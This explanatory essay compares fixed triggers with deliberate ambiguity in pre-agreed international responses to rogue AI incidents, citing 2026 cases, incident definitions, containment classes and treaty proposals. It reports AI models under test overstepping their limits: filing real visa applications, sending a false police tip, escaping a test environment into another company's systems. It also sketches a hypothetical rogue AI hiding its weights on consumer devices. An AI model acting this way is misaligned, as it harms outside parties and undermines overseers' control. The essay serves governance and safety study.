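# Fixed triggers or deliberate ambiguity in joint responses to rogue AI incidents

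## What a pre-agreed response to a rogue AI incident is

A pre-agreed response to a rogue AI incident is a commitment that governments, AI developers or both make in advance about what they will do if an AI system takes significant harmful or unauthorised actions that its operator did not instruct. The parties are loosely a coalition, because they have promised to respond together. The promised response can range from phoning another government to switching off data centres. Every such agreement needs some account of which events set it off, and supporters disagree about how specific to be. Some want a fixed trigger, a condition precise enough that the parties can tell in advance which events meet it. Others prefer strategic ambiguity, where the parties deliberately leave open which events will bring a response, what the response will be, or both.

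Commitments of this kind began to appear in autumn 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models being tested acted on real systems outside the test.

### Twenty visa applications

In one of the milder incidents, Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, was testing a model on a task that called for filling in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The model filed 20 incomplete applications for non-immigrant visas, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them. An official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), for *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that the model had not hacked or compromised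 any of the department's systems.

The applications triggered no alert at the time. Anthropic discovered them in late September, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that reviews of old test transcripts revealed the wider pattern. No public account suggests that the State Department had noticed anything before Anthropic contacted it on 8 October. The company also told the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI ("super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). The next day it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which says that the company had briefed the White House and notified each of the agencies, but does not name them.

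The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when it starts. Suppose a coalition had required its members to report incidents within 72 hours. If the clock starts when the event happens, Anthropic was more than four months late in reporting the May application. If it starts at discovery, the delay was a week or two. Another Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic also detected that incident in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained that detecting and reporting it had taken about two months. A deadline that runs from discovery would have excused most of that delay, and it would reward developers for not looking hard for incidents.

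People also disagreed about how bad the visa episode was. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact and rated the behaviour as significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force described "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told all AI companies that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, adding that "this notification and remediation process is not optional." Curi and colleagues pointed out that the leaders did not explain what would happen to a company that kept quiet.

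### Control incidents and near misses

Within days, three US agencies jointly published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, and it defines two terms.

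A *control incident* occurs when one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator has imposed, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or maintain human oversight. It can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. If an attacker hijacks an agent with planted text (a prompt injection), or has tampered with the model so that it misbehaves on cue, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed.

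A *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". If a network filter had stopped the Anthropic model just as it tried to submit the real visa form, that would presumably have been a near-miss.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The two can overlap, since an agent may break into someone else's network, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or sends an unauthorised message causes a control incident without any hacking. Hoefer thinks the visa applications fit the definition well, and this seems right, because the operator had limited the task to a practice form and the model went beyond it without being told to. Only the word "significant" is open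 to argument. The agencies apply it to the actions and not to the damage, so Anthropic's point about minimal impact does not by itself exclude the case.

A coalition could borrow these definitions, but they only sort events by kind. To have a trigger, it must also agree how severe an event must be before anyone acts. NIST, NSA and CISA leave severity scores to future work and meanwhile ask each organisation to establish its own indicators, criteria and scoring, so two developers could apply the same definition to the same event and rank it quite differently. Leaving out adversaries also creates a practical problem. For the first few hours, an agent that strays on its own may look identical to one that an attacker has hijacked, so a party that has promised to respond only to control incidents may not yet know whether it has one.

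### The condition and the obligation

Any agreement to respond has the form "if this happens, we will do that". The first half is the condition and the second half is the obligation. Drafters can make each half precise or vague independently, so there are four kinds of agreement. The clauses below are invented examples about a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone needs to run a copy.

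| | Precise obligation | Vague obligation |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise condition** | If a model's weights are running on hardware that its developer does not control, the developer alerts every party within 24 hours of finding out. | If a model's weights are running on hardware that its developer does not control, the parties take appropriate measures. |
| **Vague condition** | If a serious AI incident occurs, the developer alerts every party within 24 hours of finding out. | If a serious AI incident occurs, the parties take appropriate measures. |

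Real commitments fit these categories, though not always neatly. The Super Intelligence Force's October 2026 demand combines a vague condition (incidents involving a company's models) with a fairly exact duty to disclose immediately and a loose duty to take "swift, decisive action" to remedy harm. The clearest examples of a precise condition joined to a precise obligation come from outside AI. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Gruetzemacher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission rule that halts stock trading when prices fall fast, standards that disconnect parts of an electricity grid when its frequency becomes abnormal, and systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when it leaves its safe range. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend something similar within a single AI company, with a written policy that matches responses to defined scenarios and infrastructure that enforces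 it automatically.

A reluctant party will use any vagueness in the agreement to avoid acting, and how it does so depends on whether the condition or the obligation is vague. If the condition is vague, the party can accept that it owes an alert after any serious incident but maintain that this one was not serious. If the obligation is vague, it can concede that the incident happened, attend the meeting, and propose a working group.

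Precision is also easy to confuse with automaticity. An automatic response follows from the trigger without any further decision by the parties, as the halt in share trading does. A duty to telephone within 24 hours is precise but not automatic, because someone still has to decide to make the call. Similarly, an agreement can name an exact event and an exact countermeasure but require a vote before the countermeasure is used. The vote leaves the parties discretion, which is the freedom to decide whether and how to act once an incident has occurred.

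A precise but secret threshold differs from a vague one, although outsiders cannot tell them apart. In either case, a developer, a hostile state or an AI system cannot predict exactly what will bring a response. If two governments have privately agreed to alert one another whenever a model copies itself to a foreign server, they have a confidential fixed trigger. Their duty officers can rehearse for it, and each government will know if the other has broken its word. If they have agreed only to alert one another about "serious incidents", the governments are uncertain too, and they will start arguing over what the words mean on the day of the incident. One test would be to give the same incident file to an official from each party, in separate rooms. If the threshold is precise, both should agree on whether the incident meets it. However, a developer who has never seen a secret threshold cannot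 deliberately avoid crossing it, and neither legislatures nor the public can hold anyone to it.

Negotiators sometimes leave a term vague strategically, because they see an advantage in it, and sometimes because they have run out of time or cannot agree, and the resulting text can be identical.

### What the parties might do, and what it would cost

The obligation half covers a wide range of actions. The least demanding is notification, which means telling the other parties that something has happened. It takes almost no money and causes little disruption, but it does some harm to reputation, and a government may well hesitate to admit to a rival that one of its companies lost control of a model. Next is consultation, in which the parties discuss what they know and what to do about it. This mainly takes time, which could be the scarce resource, since Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of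 control could unfold faster than human decision cycles.

Sharing evidence is hard because the useful material (logs, transcripts and an account of which safeguard failed) is sensitive. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. Hoefer adds that a candid report of what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as it is to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Rival states have a further reason for caution, since a log of what a model did also reveals what it can do. Handing over evidence might therefore hurt some parties more than switching off one of their own machines, so the ranking of responses from least to most burdensome is only a rough guide here.

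In the remaining actions, the parties interfere with machines instead of exchanging information, and Gruetzemacher's paper is the most useful guide to these. It covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside anyone's control and regaining control would be "extremely costly", a much more serious situation than the one with the visa forms. It sorts containment measures into three classes by their effect on infrastructure.

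- *Class 0* covers targeted measures that disrupt no more than a single data centre: closer monitoring, isolating one system, a kill switch.
- *Class 1* covers cutting off computing power on a larger scale. Authorities shut down particular computing clusters or whole cloud regions, sever networks selectively or broadly, and disable autonomous robots.
- *Class 2* is the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure itself, including power supply and industrial production.

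Gruetzemacher admits that the lines between the classes are unclear. The gap between the first two may be larger than it looks from their numbering, because an AI system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread much further, so a response limited to two or three sites would probably be pointless. If nobody can tell which machines the system is using, Gruetzemacher expects the authorities may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately.

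The most extreme shutdowns would do enormous harm. Losing digital infrastructure could bring down supply chains, and losing power would interrupt medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher thinks a Class 2 shutdown would likely affect billions of people. Ordering one makes sense only if the AI system threatens something worse than the near-certain catastrophe the shutdown would cause. The paper therefore reserves it for the imminent disempowerment of humanity, and requires very high-confidence verification and the highest level of political approval. If the authorities restore the network before they have eliminated the system, the system may start up again, so the harm keeps growing until someone is sure it is gone. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that has hidden pieces of its own weights across consumer devices and waits for news that the emergency is over.

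Gruetzemacher summarises several reports on the same problem that RAND, a US research organisation, published in 2025. Two of them, led by Somani and by Boudreaux, deal mostly with institutional readiness and the case for planning at all. A third, by Vermeer, examines global technical options for stopping a rogue system: AI programs built to hunt it down or compete with it for computing resources, a shutdown of the internet, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that destroys electronics over a wide area. None of these options looks attractive. Vermeer thinks a complete global network shutdown would be particularly difficult and doubts that the competing programs could match a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher suspects that a hunter program would need to be about as unconstrained as the AI it was hunting.

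The effects of an electromagnetic pulse would cross borders, which raises the most politically difficult option, acting on another state's territory. An AI system can run on servers in a dozen countries, and Gruetzemacher writes that containing it will take either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty. The paper then sets the geopolitics aside, but a coalition would find that hard to do. Consent given in advance would turn an intrusion into cooperation, so the most valuable part of a pre-agreed response is perhaps a clause stating when one member may act inside another's data centres. Governments would also be less willing to sign that clause than any other without knowing exactly which events would activate it.

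Gruetzemacher favours automatic measures, or circuit-breakers, for accidental loss of control, as when many AI agents interact too fast for anyone to follow. These would be set up beforehand and easy to reset, and governments could introduce them now with fairly little political difficulty. If an AI system is actively working against its overseers, Gruetzemacher instead favours escalating step by step, with a human authorising each step. Class 2 measures are generally unsuitable for circuit-breakers because a false alarm would be so destructive, but Gruetzemacher allows an exception, with extreme thresholds, for cases in which humans can no longer carry out containment themselves. The framework is conceptual and untested, since nobody has yet had to contain such a system.

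### The US–China incident channel

The commitment between states that has drawn the most attention so far is among the least demanding in this range. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported the announcement and noted that the Chinese state news agency Xinhua mentioned only a discussion of issues "relating to AI". *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the American side had kept export controls on AI chips out of the proposal and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

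President Trump and President Xi met in Washington later that week. As the summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night, on Friday 25 September, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, with its next exchange due by November. The fact sheet also said the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed the agreement on Saturday in almost the same words, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI". ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, and neither defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel,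 or what each side would tell the other.

In a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The speech offered more than the September texts, but all it added about what would trigger an alert was the word "serious". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reviewed the public statements and found nothing on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

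The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for the two countries to address AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, but BigGo is an aggregator, so the phrase deserves some caution. The most concrete result came from Bessent, who said on television the next day that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,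 Bessent says*, 2026). That principle doesn't specify when either government should contact the other about a rogue model. The dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have published an alert threshold, a staffing arrangement or a duty to follow up. Under the scheme above, the channel has a vague condition and barely any obligation. According to EconoTimes, Bessent's position was that each government should have the means to warn the other quickly when one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. That would not oblige either government to give a warning. It also covers only a government's own models, and leaves open what either government should do if it notices one of the other country's models misbehaving.

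It is harder to tell whether the vagueness is deliberate. The governments may have agreed on a precise threshold and kept it secret, or they may have chosen loose wording because it suits them both. Most likely, the arrangement is unfinished. On 11 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) still described the channel as something the two countries planned to establish.

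The incidents of 2026 give some idea of the cases a threshold would have to separate. Twenty unprocessed visa forms on an American website would hardly justify alerting the Chinese government. The incident OpenAI disclosed in July is harder to classify. Its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers in many countries share AI models. A Chinese official might reasonably have expected a warning, but it would have been equally reasonable for an American official to consider the incident a domestic matter between two companies.

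## The case for fixed triggers

Supporters of fixed triggers want governments and developers to decide in advance which events will oblige them to act. Most proposals for AI build on the if-then commitment, which leading developers began to adopt in late 2023. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes this as a commitment that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay releasing or even building the model if necessary. For example, if a model could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that ordinary users can't easily get that help from it.

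Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire and sketches six. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one is the ability to make professional persuasion much cheaper, and the last is the ability to automate AI research itself. A good tripwire could plausibly lead to very large harm, which Karnofsky puts at a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguards should be hard enough to build that developers have to start early. Testers should also be able to design a "limit eval" for it, the hardest practical test of the capability, such as having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon.

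These tripwires concern what a model can do, and developers test for them before anyone is harmed. In a joint response to rogue AI incidents, the trigger is usually something a model has already done. The reasons for deciding the "if" and the "then" in advance still apply fairly well, but the evidence comes from logs and witness accounts instead of test scores.

### Making the promise believable

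Any party can promise to cut off a data centre, but doing so is expensive, so the other parties have reason to doubt the promise. Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can strengthen its position by giving up its own freedom to back down. The political scientist James Fearon built on this in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which describes two ways a government can show that it means a threat. It can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops it may never use, or it can tie its hands by arranging to face a penalty only if it backs down, typically the anger of voters who heard the promise. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely.

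Tying one's hands works only if other people can tell when the promise has been broken, and this is where precision comes in. Suppose that cutting off a cloud region would cost a government *C* and bring it a benefit *B*, which is smaller than *C* because most of the protection goes to other countries. If the government does nothing and the other parties agree that it broke its word, it loses *R* in reputation. Let *q* be the probability that they do agree. The government acts only if

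*B* + *qR* > *C*

Suppose, using invented figures, that *C* = 10, *B* = 6 and *R* = 8. If the clause covers "serious incidents", a government that stays idle can plausibly say that this one wasn't serious, so *q* might be 0.3. Then *B* + *qR* is 8.4, which is less than *C*, and the government does nothing. A clause that names the event might raise *q* to 0.9. That change in wording alone would bring *B* + *qR* to 13.2, and the government would act.

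In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes backing such promises with money. A public authority would keep a registry of possible AI emergencies. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a response plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when a trigger they had declared was met. Such a bond is close to Fearon's tied hands. It needs a precise trigger even more than a reputation does, because someone has to rule on whether the money is lost.

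Schelling and Fearon were writing about governments that threaten other governments, but it is not obvious who the adversary is in a rogue AI incident. Few people would expect a treaty to deter a model that has strayed from its task, so the promise to respond has to convince partners and developers instead. Partners will switch off their own machines only if they expect others to do the same. Developers decide how much to spend on containment partly by guessing what will happen if it fails, though a guaranteed rescue may also make them careless (moral hazard).

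### Acting within hours

A simpler argument for fixed triggers is speed. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) starts from the view that rapid progress on global AI rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. But decision-makers in a crisis have little time, and Chatham House concludes that they should not have to negotiate from scratch. It recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements, with scope and main obligations that states settle in advance and modules that they can adapt to the crisis.

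Pre-agreed red lines would activate parts of these agreements. Crossing a line on AI-enabled biological weapons, for example, might start a procedure for reporting threats. Within each country, predefined conditions would automatically activate emergency powers to demand data quickly, restrict an AI service temporarily and open international channels, all subject to judicial limits. Companies would use the same red lines to coordinate their own responses, including shutting down models and issuing patches. Chatham House leaves governments and companies to define the red lines.

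Someone has to detect an incident, decide whether it qualifies, authorise a response and carry it out. How much time a fixed trigger saves depends on which of these steps is slow. It shortens the second, and an automatic response removes the third. Suppose an AI agent doubles the number of servers it is running on every three hours. If the parties spend a day arguing over whether this is serious, they will face 256 times as many servers as when they started. Fixed triggers don't speed up detection. Anthropic's visa applications went unnoticed for months, and no wording in an agreement would have brought the alert forward.

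Chatham House's main historical example also supports only part of the claim. American officials drafted an amendment phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, years before governments were ready to agree on it, and the draft helped governments adopt the Kigali Amendment relatively quickly in 2016. That is a good reason to prepare a text in advance, but it provides little evidence about whether a trigger can produce a sound decision overnight.

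### One signal for many parties

A coalition also has to act together, and for some responses partial cooperation may be almost worthless. If nine countries cut off a rogue system and a tenth doesn't, the system can keep running in the tenth.

Suppose each of ten governments has an 80% chance of judging that an ambiguous incident qualifies for a joint response. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten agree is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a precise clause raises each government's chance to 98%, the chance that all ten agree rises to about 82%. In practice, governments consult one another, so their judgements would not be independent and the gap between 11% and 82% would be smaller. But consulting takes time, and each government may be waiting to see what the others do.

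Schelling thought that simple lines were especially useful here. Armies on both sides of the Second World War refrained from using poison gas on the battlefield without ever negotiating a limit. He doubted that they could have settled on "some gas" instead of "no gas" without discussion, because they would have had to agree on how much, where and in what circumstances.

Mengesha also draws on climate change experiments in which players contribute money to keep their group from crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players don't know where the threshold lies, cooperation collapses, even among those who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Each player becomes less confident that the others will pay, and so pays less. The comparison with treaties is loose, because the threshold in the games represents a fact of nature, while the parties to a treaty set their own. Still, doubt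 about what others will do would plausibly weaken cooperation in a coalition too. Mengesha notes that nuclear regulators share a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents, so they don't have to argue over definitions during one.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is the most prominent attempt to get governments to agree on such lines. Its organisers launched it at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 signatories, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. The call asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable red lines for AI, with robust enforcement. Its examples include a ban on AI systems that copy themselves without human approval.

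The fixed-trigger approach borrows from arms control. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines treat some risks as intolerable and prohibit them outright. The paper traces the AI version to the 2024 Seoul summit, where 27 nations and the European Union signed a ministerial statement and 16 developers signed safety commitments.

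The Call's deadline is weeks away and governments have not met it. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks, and gave them another year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Even if governments adopted the Call's red lines, a coalition would still need to write down how its members would respond when one is crossed. For example, a ban on self-copying AI would specify what developers must prevent, but not what the Japanese government should do after a model in Texas has copied itself to Osaka.

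### Deciding before the pressure starts

Promising to stop is easier before there is anything to lose by stopping. A developer with a finished model has customers waiting and competitors close behind, and a government may have an election coming. Supporters of fixed triggers therefore want both to commit before they face these pressures. Mengesha expects resistance to such commitments because codified triggers limit what managers can do, while ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

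Developers have already tried binding themselves through safety policies built around capability thresholds, in roughly the if-then form that Karnofsky describes. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it also added tracked capability levels in some domains. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds, "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could open up unprecedented new ones. The second version of the framework dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

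On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests on a forthcoming model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and that it was monitoring all of the model's agentic uses for risky actions. This is good evidence for the arguments about speed and self-binding. OpenAI had first published the framework in December 2023, well before its models came near such capabilities, so it did not have to invent a standard while deciding how to respond.

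But the announcement obliged nobody else to do anything. OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations on testing, but outside involvement went no further. Google did not have to check its own models, and no government had a duty to respond. Mengesha describes the developers' triggers as clear but internal, and divided by type of hazard. They also don't cover some of the cases where a coalition would most need them. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further, for which existing policies have no explicit trigger or response procedure.

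Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is for one company to bind itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next capability level. Anthropic changed this approach in version 3.0, in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

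This could be evidence that self-binding fails, because the company loosened the commitment before the situation it feared had arisen. Supporters of joint triggers can reply that a joint agreement would address the reason it failed. Anthropic takes a step in that direction with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. It aims to follow the industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too. This is the nearest thing to a joint trigger in the three policies, but it is still a promise that Anthropic made alone.

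### Making inaction visible

Publishing a trigger lets outsiders ask why nobody has acted on it, as they did in November 2026 with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate and automation is a plausible cause. "Double" means two years' progress in one, so researchers who would normally make training 9 times as effective in a year would make it 81 times as effective.

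Early that month, the company warned investors in a share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had been studying the question with access to Anthropic's non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The next day, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compared METR's findings with the definition in Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed. Cotra works at METR but was not part of this project.

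On 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The company was not certain, but thought its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself.

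The published definition gave METR and Cotra something to check, and it made silence awkward for the company. Nobody could have had this argument about a promise to take "appropriate measures if research accelerates". But the definition also used vague words such as "expect" and "plausible", which left room for several days of disagreement among informed people looking at much the same evidence. That would be too long for an incident that spreads in hours.

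Once again, the consequences stayed within one company. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes doing ambitious security research, keeping logs of all critical AI development, and publishing risk reports with outside review. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to require more of everyone. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed frontier AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves.

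### A treaty with numbers in it

The most precise joint limits come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, would probably kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent this.

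They define the main limits by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Coalition authorities must approve and monitor it |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The upper limit is strict, at about a quarter of the computation used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. To make the limits enforceable, the treaty would also require anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach well beyond the largest companies.

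Scher and colleagues chose to limit operations because inspectors can check them. Large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and the coalition can track these from the factory onwards. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how many operations it takes to produce a dangerous model. They set the limit low because they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

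The treaty combines a precise condition with a loose obligation. Everyone would know which training runs break the rules, but the response to a violation starts with diplomacy and sanctions and may escalate to whatever "other means" countries have to disrupt the work. This may be as much as any drafter could hope for, since few governments would sign a treaty committing them to sabotage on a fixed schedule. The treaty is also designed to prevent rogue AI, so it would need further clauses to cover incidents involving a model that already exists. Its drafters concede that the political will for it is missing and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

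### When the line drifts from the danger

The number of operations used to train a model is only a proxy for how dangerous it is, and the relationship between the two changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone. For this reason the treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, a restriction its drafters call controversial and normally a bad idea.

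AI researchers raised the same difficulty when Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked them about red lines in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Red lines are limits that, if crossed, should bring a big response from developers or governments. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were divided on whether red lines were a good way of dealing with it, and even supporters saw problems.

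A forecaster at a nonprofit stated the central objection, that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk people worry about. "No autonomous self-improvement" captures the worry, but nobody knows how to measure it. A score on a particular test is easy to measure, but a harmless model might pass the test and a dangerous one might fail it. Other participants doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or thought that any line drawn now would look silly in a few years. One participant worried that a line set too early would hold back useful work and that a line set too late would be useless.

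Several participants preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting on how far companies have automated their research. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured such measures, but in the results only five clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds. Transparency measures and thresholds are compatible, and a duty to report must still specify what to report.

The interviews are limited evidence about joint responses because Field and colleagues did not choose participants at random and asked about thresholds for research automation, not about incidents. The interviews also ended months before the incidents of 2026. Whether a model has reached another company's servers is a more definite question than whether it can improve itself, so the drift may be less severe for incident triggers. The best defence of fixed lines in the study came from a former researcher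 at a leading company, who called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

Karnofsky would deal with drift by revising the tripwires, which begin as educated guesses, as developers learn from tests and from attempts to build safeguards. Waiting for thoroughly researched tripwires could take years, and models would keep improving in the meantime. Scher and colleagues would also let the parties change their limits after the treaty takes effect, and would require only a small number of governments to agree so that changes can happen quickly.

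However, a party that can easily revise its trigger is not really bound by it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of those changes may well have been improvements, but a partner relying on the February text would have had to keep checking whether it still applied. Coalition members could require one another's consent before anyone loosens a trigger, and could rule out changes during an incident. These rules would also slow them down when they had good reason to tighten a trigger.

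## The case for deliberate ambiguity

In 1954 the United States signed a deliberately vague defence treaty. Mao Zedong had declared that Taiwan should be "liberated", and his forces had begun shelling Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese coast held by Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists. The Eisenhower administration promised to defend Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores islands and "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement", which left open whether it would defend Quemoy. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, called the strategy "deterrence by uncertainty".

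Benson explains in *Constructing International Security* that the administration wanted the uncertainty to make Mao fear that an attack on Quemoy would bring in the Americans, and to make Chiang fear that it wouldn't. A firm promise might have encouraged Chiang to provoke the Communists and leave American forces to fight the resulting war. The administration worried less about this on Taiwan and the Pescadores, so it could be firm there. The offshore islands were small, scattered and a few miles from the mainland, and both sides started skirmishes there, so American officials would have struggled to tell who was to blame if fighting broke out.

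The administration also sent different messages to the Nationalists and the Communists. It insisted on exchanging secret notes with the Nationalists, which made clear that the United States would decide for itself whether to help them. Meanwhile, Dulles and Eisenhower boasted that they would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons against Communist China.

The United States later became ambiguous about Taiwan itself. It ended the treaty after recognising the government in Beijing in 1979, and Modern War Institute's *The Corcyra Dilemma* notes that Washington has deliberately stopped short of an unconditional guarantee. According to Payne (2021) in *The Taiwan Question*, American governments have since tried to avoid two outcomes. Too much support could encourage Taiwan's leaders to declare formal independence, and too little could leave the Chinese Communist Party feeling free to settle the matter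 by force.

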